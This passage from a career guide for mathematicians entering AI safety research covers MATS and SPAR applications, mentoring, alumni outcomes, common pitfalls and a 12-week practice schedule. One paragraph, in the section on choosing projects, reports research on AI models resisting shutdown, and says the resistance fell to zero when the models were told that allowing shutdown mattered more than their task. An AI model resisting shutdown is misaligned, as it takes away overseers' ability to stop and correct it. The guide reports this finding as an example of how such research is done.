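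The ratings also only partly distinguish between a fellow's different qualities. Mentors score fellows separately on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in these scores.

MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 people who failed the main gate in summer 2026 but reached the final stage because their coding scores were in the top 10%. Mentors ranked five of them, but ranked none of the 14 finalists with the lowest combined scores among those who had advanced in the normal way. A mathematician should therefore practise until the coding test is comfortable, but has little reason to continue after that.

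Nothing else in an application predicts mentors' ratings very well. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the application data together explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts. Even these figures overstate the relationship, because five unrelated measurements would explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people by chance, and nine would explain about 14% among 67 people or 17% among 55. A rejection is weak evidence of how someone would have done, and MATS encourages people to reapply.

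### What a mathematician should submit

One finished experiment, with public code and a clear write-up of a few pages, helps an applicant most. It gives a mentor evidence of empirical ability that a list of theorems can't, and it may make the applicant's research seem more relevant to the stream.

Nanda wants an application to teach him something. He looks for a hypothesis about how a model works, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of both. His interests have changed since he co-wrote the paper on addition modulo 113. He is now fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering networks and prefers to study the broad behaviour of language models or put interpretability to practical use. Analysing another tiny network that multiplies group elements is a natural project for an algebraist, but it would therefore be a risky choice for his stream.

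A better choice would use mathematics to make a prediction about a language model. The logistic lemma from the earlier experiment on honest answers does this by relating the gain on each question to inner products with the training questions. A 20-hour test on a small open-weight model might go as follows.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write down the prediction and what would count against it | 1 |
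| Get the model answering questions and read 50 answers | 3 |
| Fine-tune it with LoRA, using three seeds | 3 |
| Label answers without knowing which model gave them | 4 |
| Repeat the comparison using shared words instead of inner products | 2 |
| Look for other explanations | 3 |
| Write it up | 4 |

Suppose there are 200 test questions. The half with the larger inner products improves by 9 points and the other half by 3. If 16% of answers change in each half, as in the earlier paired example, the difference of 6 points has a standard error of about 5.6 points, before allowing for variation between seeds. Dividing the questions by word overlap instead gives gains of 8 and 4 points. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the lemma is right, and word overlap predicts the gains about as well. An application that reports this should still be respectable, because Nanda values scepticism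 and good decisions, but one that claimed the lemma had been confirmed would be poor.

The rest of the application should be specific. SPAR advises applicants to name tools, models and projects instead of writing "ML experience", and to explain why a proposed experiment would work as well as what it is. A mathematician should describe a computation in enough detail for a stranger to see what was hard about it. "Wrote a program in Python that searched 40 million graphs for a counterexample" is much better than "experience with computational methods". Referees should have seen the applicant do research, and ideally at least one should have supervised the experiment.

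A publication record also helps. In MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, reviewers' assessments of it are the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later papers. The published evidence doesn't separate pure mathematics papers from others, so it would be optimistic to expect a good topology paper to count as much as one on neural networks.

Applicants also have to check each programme's rules on AI. MATS forbids applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a form or test explicitly allows it. Nanda strongly recommends using them for both code and prose, but will reject anything that reads like careless machine output. Applicants who break the rules can be passed over despite good scores. In MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 24 people whom MATS had flagged for misusing AI averaged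 64.2 points, close to the highest tier's 64.4, but mentors ranked 12% of them, compared with 47% of the highest tier.

Mathematicians with an established research record can also apply to the MATS Residency's Bridge track, which is for people moving in from other fields. Applicants submit one work sample, two references and a research plan, and may use AI assistance if they disclose it. The next application window opens in March 2027. MATS's theory track or the Iliad Fellowship may suit mathematicians who would rather prove theorems better.

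### Working in a programme

A MATS fellow can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and stalled projects. That leaves most of a 40-hour week for unsupervised work. Mathematicians with a doctorate will be used to this amount of contact, but not to the deadlines. Fellows usually hand in a research plan about halfway through, which is around week five of a ten-week programme, and present a poster at the end. It helps to have a first result, even a bad one, by week three.

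Nanda spends an hour and a half a week with each pair of fellows. He thinks a supervisor mainly contributes research taste. Taste takes years to acquire because feedback is slow, but it takes little time to apply. A supervisor can say in a few minutes that a project has reached a dead end, or point out another explanation for a result. The fellows still have to do the coding and notice when something looks wrong.

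A fellow therefore gets more out of the meeting by bringing a decision to discuss than by reporting progress. In the example above, the fellow could bring the two pairs of gains, ten raw answers, and the choice between collecting 1,000 more questions and dropping the lemma. A mathematician who brings a cleaner proof of the lemma will probably get less help, because the proof was not in doubt.

Mentors have reasons to want fellows who can work independently. In the survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95% of mentors said that taking on one more person would leave them less time for their own projects. In some cohorts, fellows chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme more often than any other option, but only 38% chose it in winter 2023–24, so much of the benefit must come from elsewhere. The median fellow credited research management with about ten extra productive hours over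 the programme, which is useful but modest.

The main programme is too short for many papers. Nanda's fellows often use the extension to finish theirs, and he reports that all his recent fellows have published at a leading machine-learning conference as joint first authors. His results are unusual because he picks about eight people after watching 32 candidates do research. MATS decides who gets an extension using the mentor's endorsement and reviews of the fellow's anonymised plan and poster, so a badly written plan needlessly puts a promising project's extension at risk.

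SPAR is less intensive. Its mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week on their projects, according to SPAR, and teams present at an online Demo Day after three months. A participant working the minimum five hours a week will have put in about 65 hours by then. In that time, a beginner can contribute to a shared paper but could hardly lead one.

### What happens to alumni

MATS reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. Its surveys give more detail but miss many alumni. In 2024, 72 alumni from the first four cohorts replied, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing independent research.

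There were about 157 alumni in those cohorts, so 85 didn't reply. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably nearer 90%, but the survey can't establish that, because people whose careers have gone well are more likely to answer.

The surveys also can't show what difference MATS made. When Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would have done that winter without it, 37% said they would have done alignment research, with or without a mentor. Many of the others might have moved into the field a little later. As with ARENA, a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative.

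Alumni credit both what they learned and how MATS looks to employers. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS counted how many named each way the programme had helped them: 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. In the accompanying text, MATS claims that connections and CVs dominated the answers, but the counts don't support this.

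Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It reports that over 65% have published work from the fellowship and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. An earlier job description gave higher figures, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% receiving job offers. The lower figures don't necessarily mean the programme has got worse, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and some people turn down offers. Anthropic says mathematicians have been among its successful fellows, but neither it nor MATS publishes outcomes by discipline.

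## Where mathematicians get stuck, and how to tell

No programme publishes separate results for mathematicians, so most of the evidence on where they struggle comes from individuals' accounts of their own careers. Few of these accounts are detailed, and people who gave up are probably less likely to write one.

### Four people and their training

Neel Nanda's account is the fullest. He was on Britain's Mathematical Olympiad team and finished a pure mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020. He took the hardest pure courses he could, but said in the Future of Life Institute's *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks* that he was burning out on abstract work by the end. He then spent a year on internships at three research groups, working on theory, robustness and interpretability, but recalls in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that nothing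 he did that year really clicked. Next he worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability. He became sure he wanted to stay in the field only after he had left Anthropic and led the study of addition modulo 113, which came out less than three years after his degree.

Jacob Hilton moved from theory to experimental work and back. According to his MATS biography, *Jacob Hilton*, he has a doctorate in set theory from Leeds, worked at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, and now runs ARC. The biography gives no dates and mentions no difficulties.

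Alfred Wong studied mathematics at Cambridge for two years, then switched to engineering because he saw no future for himself in pure maths. After jobs in optics and trading, he began teaching himself from ARENA's material during a career break around 2023. By October 2025, when he told this story in *From Maths to Models*, he had replicated several papers but was still looking for a job. His two most promising interviews, at a coding start-up and a drug discovery company, had ended in rejection.

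The fourth is nicf, a forum commenter and former research mathematician who worked in AI research "for a little while". The commenter is anonymous and doesn't say there whether that work involved alignment, so the comment is weaker evidence.

What follows therefore draws mostly on Nanda's views. Much of it concerns other people's mistakes, which he has had a good chance to observe while mentoring about 50 people. He told 80,000 Hours that his own success was mostly luck, including good timing, so a newcomer who copies his path shouldn't expect the same result.

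### Preparatory reading that never ends

A learner who is stuck reading can explain ten papers but hasn't made a plot. Nanda's guide, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, warns that academics often read for months before writing any code. He allows a month at most for the basics.

People often read too much because they overestimate what they need to know, a view Nanda and Smith share. The software engineer Jay Bailey believed he needed a full linear algebra course before he could start using PyTorch, which he calls "very far from true" in *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*. Others can't settle on a direction. One reader of Nanda's guide kept finding articles that recommended a different kind of work, reconsidered each time, and got much less done than he would have if he had tried something.

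Several people admit to spending too much time reading theory, but none of them is clearly a mathematician. In *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far*, for example, someone better suited to engineering regrets it. Mathematicians may be more prone to this problem, since research in many of their fields requires years of reading, but the accounts don't show that.

The remedy is a project small enough to finish in a weekend. Nanda says many newcomers to interpretability do one when applying to his stream, and he thinks it's a better way than reading to find out whether they'd like the work.

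One argument for long study comes from a commenter on a collection of machine-learning maths resources, who argued that fluency comes from hundreds of hours of exercises and proofs, and that people who only watch lectures forget the material. A mathematician has already put in those hours for linear algebra, though perhaps not for statistics. Some research also needs much deeper foundations. One mathematician recalls picking up Sumio Watanabe's book on algebraic geometry and statistical learning, the source of the learning coefficient, and not understanding any of it. Years later, he returned to it because of a paper on how AI performance improves with scale.

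A mathematician should keep reading if she can name the theorem she needs and the experiment she needs it for. If she can't name either, she should probably stop reading and run an experiment.

### Choosing projects for their mathematics

The sign of this problem is that the mathematician would be disappointed by a simple answer. Nanda told the Future of Life Institute that it is very easy to invent an elaborate, elegant hypothesis about a network when something boring is going on. The comment by nicf suggests this happens because mathematicians mainly want to know why a result is true rather than whether it is. That instinct is useful once there is a result to explain.

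For example, researchers trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that its activations encoded the position of the pieces. Linear probes for black and white pieces didn't work, so the researchers needed nonlinear ones. A geometer might have started studying the curved surface on which the network stored the board.

Nanda's explanation in The Inside View is much simpler. The network plays both colours, so it stores whether each piece belongs to the player about to move. For an occupied square, let s be 1 if the piece belongs to that player and −1 if it doesn't. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black exactly when st = 1. The four possible pairs (s, t) are the corners of a square, with black on one diagonal and white on the other, so a straight line can put at most three corners on the correct side. A probe for s avoids this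 problem, so the researchers needed different labels rather than a more complicated geometry.

The cause of the resistance to shutdown mentioned earlier could be found without looking inside the network. According to Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda, a colleague of Nanda's found it by reading the models' written reasoning. Telling the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing their task reduced the resistance to zero.

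The remedy is to write down the most boring explanation first and test it with the simplest method available. This advice rests mainly on Nanda's experience as a researcher and supervisor, because none of the other three describes making this mistake.

It is still reasonable for a mathematician to choose a research area partly because she enjoys its mathematics, as long as each experiment answers a question about the model. Nanda says that liking interpretability and being good at it make him so much more productive that he wouldn't switch to a field twice as important. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is by someone with a software background who left after trying for four years. He had concentrated on machine learning because it seemed most relevant, but later thought he might have done better with programming-language theory, which already interested him.

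### Avoiding debugging

A mathematician who avoids debugging starts many new runs and explains few of them. When a number looks wrong, she tries another seed, gives the code to an agent or goes back to the derivation. This is probably because she often learned some mathematics from a mistake in a proof, but learns nothing about neural networks from most bugs.

There is little evidence for this problem. None of the four mentions having it, although Nanda worried before joining Anthropic that interpretability would be too tedious for him, and he still isn't very excited by the detailed parts. It may be less common than mathematicians fear, or people may leave it out because it is dull to read about.

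Rounding error can make a loss curve drop to zero in steps. When a network scores the right answer far above the others, the program typically computes the loss as the logarithm of 1 plus some tiny terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, a figure Nanda has cited in connection with grokking. If the terms add up to much less than that gap, the sum rounds to 1 and the loss becomes exactly zero. A mathematician who sees such a curve can work this out by hand and will then know that the steps don't reflect learning.

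A simple remedy is to keep a list of bugs. For each one, the learner writes a guess about the cause before asking an agent, and the real cause in one line afterward. If most of the entries for the real cause are "the agent fixed it", she isn't learning to debug.

### Staying with toy models too long

Nanda is most critical of people who come to alignment through theoretical arguments. They write detailed proposals about toy models but never include a step for checking whether real language models work the same way. The Inside View quotes him calling real models "messy and ugly and cursed", but he thinks researchers have to study them anyway.

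Toy models are attractive because they give clean answers and sometimes allow proofs, but even the answers about the toy may be wrong. Nanda co-wrote the representation account of how networks multiply group elements, and correcting it took two more papers. According to Wiblin, Nanda says of the last one, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure."

The remedy is to choose a measurement that also makes sense in a larger model. Induction heads are the best example. Olah's team, including Nanda, discovered them in a two-layer, attention-only model. The attention measurement that identifies them, which ARENA students also use, works in any transformer. The team found the same heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Nanda later found them in one with 70 billion. A measurement that depends on the group structure of the inputs can't transfer this way.

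ARC's research gives the best reason to stay with clean problems for longer. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a statistical physicist who spent two weeks there, explains that ARC now aims to understand a network from the inside at least as well as one could by running it on many inputs. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of all three is below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than testing could establish. If the conditions always occur together, the bound is only 10⁻¹⁰, so nearly all the difficulty is in justifying the assumption of independence.

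The physicist had expected ARC's work to be abstract, but found people at a whiteboard arguing about concrete combinatorics problems. These problems are steps towards a method that might later work on large models, and aren't meant to describe current ones. A mathematician can therefore have good reason to spend a year on toy models, provided she can say what result she needs from the toy case before moving to a harder one. If she is making a claim about language models, she should test it on one within a week or two of getting the toy result.

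### Working alone

A mathematician may be stuck if nobody else has seen any of her results for two weeks. She might not notice anything wrong, because thinking alone for a month was normal in her old job.

Nanda, Wong and Bailey all describe needing other people. Nanda began to feel less insecure at Anthropic when Olah told him he had made a real contribution. As a supervisor, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. Wong needed contacts to find work. Someone he knew told him bluntly that he had to build a public profile and a network, and both of his promising interviews came through referrals. Bailey often lacked information that his collaborator had, but assumed a smarter person wouldn't need to ask.

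Good mentors are scarce, so the practical remedy is to work with a collaborator or another learner. The two could meet for half an hour a week, each bringing one plot and one question.

Working with a partner can also hide that someone would be stuck alone. *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes a two-week research sprint in which Bailey worked with someone younger and faster who had already thought about the project. The partner did most of the work in the first week, then suggested that they continue separately. Bailey had no idea how to proceed and gave up after a few days. Each person should own a part of the project and be able to explain why the next experiment is worth running.

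One advantage of working alone is that it's clear who did the work. Nanda did the modular addition study after leaving Anthropic, and says it showed him he could lead research rather than just help with someone else's.

### Becoming a beginner again

Self-doubt is the most widely shared difficulty. Wong has at times felt "foolish or useless" for attempting the change. Nanda was insecure about whether he could contribute, even with an Olympiad record and a job at Anthropic. Experienced programmers feel it too. Greg Brockman had already co-founded OpenAI when he set out to learn machine learning, and in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* he remembers slow progress, no sense of flow and real doubt that he would ever be good at it.

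One sign that a mathematician is stuck is that she goes back to proving things after every failed run, because proofs still make her feel competent, and another is that she stops showing people her work. The best remedy in these accounts is to get a small result of her own. Nanda's guide recommends first learning the skills with the fastest feedback, such as writing and running an experiment, and leaving research taste until later. He also says that people often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, so confusion in the third week isn't evidence of failure.

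Low productivity is easy to mistake for a character flaw. Bailey struggled to put in the hours on one project and thought he had a general problem with work, but later realised that he hadn't known how to start the task. Such self-doubt may also be accurate. A commenter on his post objected to explaining these emotions away, since feeling like a burden on a project can be important information. One way to find out is to try a smaller task with a clear first step, and if the person can put in the hours on that, the original task was the problem.

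The distress in nicf's comment comes instead from worry about what will happen to mathematics if AI becomes better at proving theorems, and learning PyTorch won't help with that.

### A software engineer with the opposite problem

Bailey had worked as a software engineer for three or four years and knew little machine learning. At MATS, surrounded by ambitious people who wanted to solve the whole alignment problem, he spent a lot of time trying to improve his mathematics. He later called this counterproductive, because he was never going to catch up with people who had pure maths degrees and had competed in the Olympiad.

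He then moved to interpretability, where the early stages went well because they needed engineering. He worked through *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a proof-based textbook that was far more rigorous than he needed, though it did teach him what a basis really is. After he had tried the obvious techniques, he didn't know what to do next and found the work a drudgery. A mathematician is more likely to have plenty of ideas for the next experiment but be unable to get the program to run.

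Bailey solved this by doing engineering tasks for his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, who was better than him at both research and engineering. If Bloom did research five times as fast as Bailey and engineering twice as fast, to use Bailey's illustrative figures, an hour of engineering by Bailey would free half an hour of Bloom's time. Bloom could use it to do as much research as Bailey would in two and a half hours. Bailey later evaluated models for the British government's AI task force, where he expected to be useful immediately.

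With the numbers reversed, the same arithmetic would have a mathematician do the analysis and leave the code to an engineer, which makes sense on a team with a deadline. But the arithmetic leaves out that she gets faster at debugging by doing it, so in her first few months she should do plenty of the work she is bad at.

### A 12-week schedule

The schedule below is an untested illustration for someone with a mathematics doctorate, basic Python, 20 hours a week, a coding agent and one other person willing to look at her results.

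| End of week | What she can show someone | If she can't, the likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Her own GPT-2 code, giving the same outputs as an existing version | She read instead of coding, or spent days on one bug without asking |
| 4 | The induction heads in GPT-2, found with her own test, and a list of bugs with their causes | She left the debugging to an agent |
| 6 | One page on each of three projects that took one to five days | The projects were too big |
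| 8 | A plot from a language model that people actually use, with a baseline | She is still perfecting a toy model |
| 10 | The same comparison on new data, and an answer to someone else's objection | Nobody else has seen the plot |
| 12 | A public write-up, with code that another person has run | She is waiting for a result that feels worthy of a mathematician |

For the project in weeks 7 to 10, she could test whether a model represents the days of the week as a circle, a hunch that Nanda's guide mentions. The idea isn't new, but that doesn't matter much in a first project. She averages the activations for each day over many prompts, projects the seven averages onto a plane and checks their order around the centre. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 6! = 720 ways, and two of them are right, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, so a random order has a 1 in 360 chance of being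 right. But if she checks all 45 planes formed by pairs of ten directions, the chance that at least one shows the right order at random could be as high as 45/360, or 12.5%.

Finding the days in the right order still doesn't show that the model uses the circle. So she asks the model which day comes two days after Monday, and rotates the activations for Monday by two-sevenths of a turn, to where Wednesday lies. If the model uses the circle for this task, its answer should change from Wednesday to Friday. As a baseline, she rotates the activations by the same angle in randomly chosen planes.

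A negative result counts as a result under this schedule, so a miss means having no result at all. After one miss, the mathematician keeps the project but changes how she works, by halving the task or asking for help. After two misses in a row, she drops the project and spends the next two weeks on a different kind of work, such as testing a model's behaviour instead of its activations.

This rule will sometimes be wrong. Suppose someone well suited to the work misses a quarter of the deadlines through illness or bad luck, and the misses are independent. The chance that they miss two in a row somewhere in the six is 24%. For someone who misses 60% of deadlines, it is 81%. Changing course after a single miss would flag nearly everyone in the second group, but also 82% of the first. Since waiting for two in a row still flags about a quarter of well-suited people, it should lead her to change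 projects rather than leave the field.

From week 7, she also needs a reason to continue with a project even if it is producing results. Nanda recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks, reviewing what went wrong for an hour or two after each, and dropping the project by default unless it seems truly promising. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes a project without such a rule, on which its author worked 453 hours over 10 to 12 months. The project led to a workshop paper, but the author thinks the team should have published what it had at the end of the original programme and stopped. The team would have had 11 chances to do that if it had decided whether to continue after every 40 hours of the author's work.

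If a mathematician changes direction and then misses two more deadlines in a row, she should ask whether she wants to know the answers to her research questions. If she does, a course with instructors or a better-matched partner may be enough. If only the proofs kept her interested, she has a good reason to apply for theory posts.
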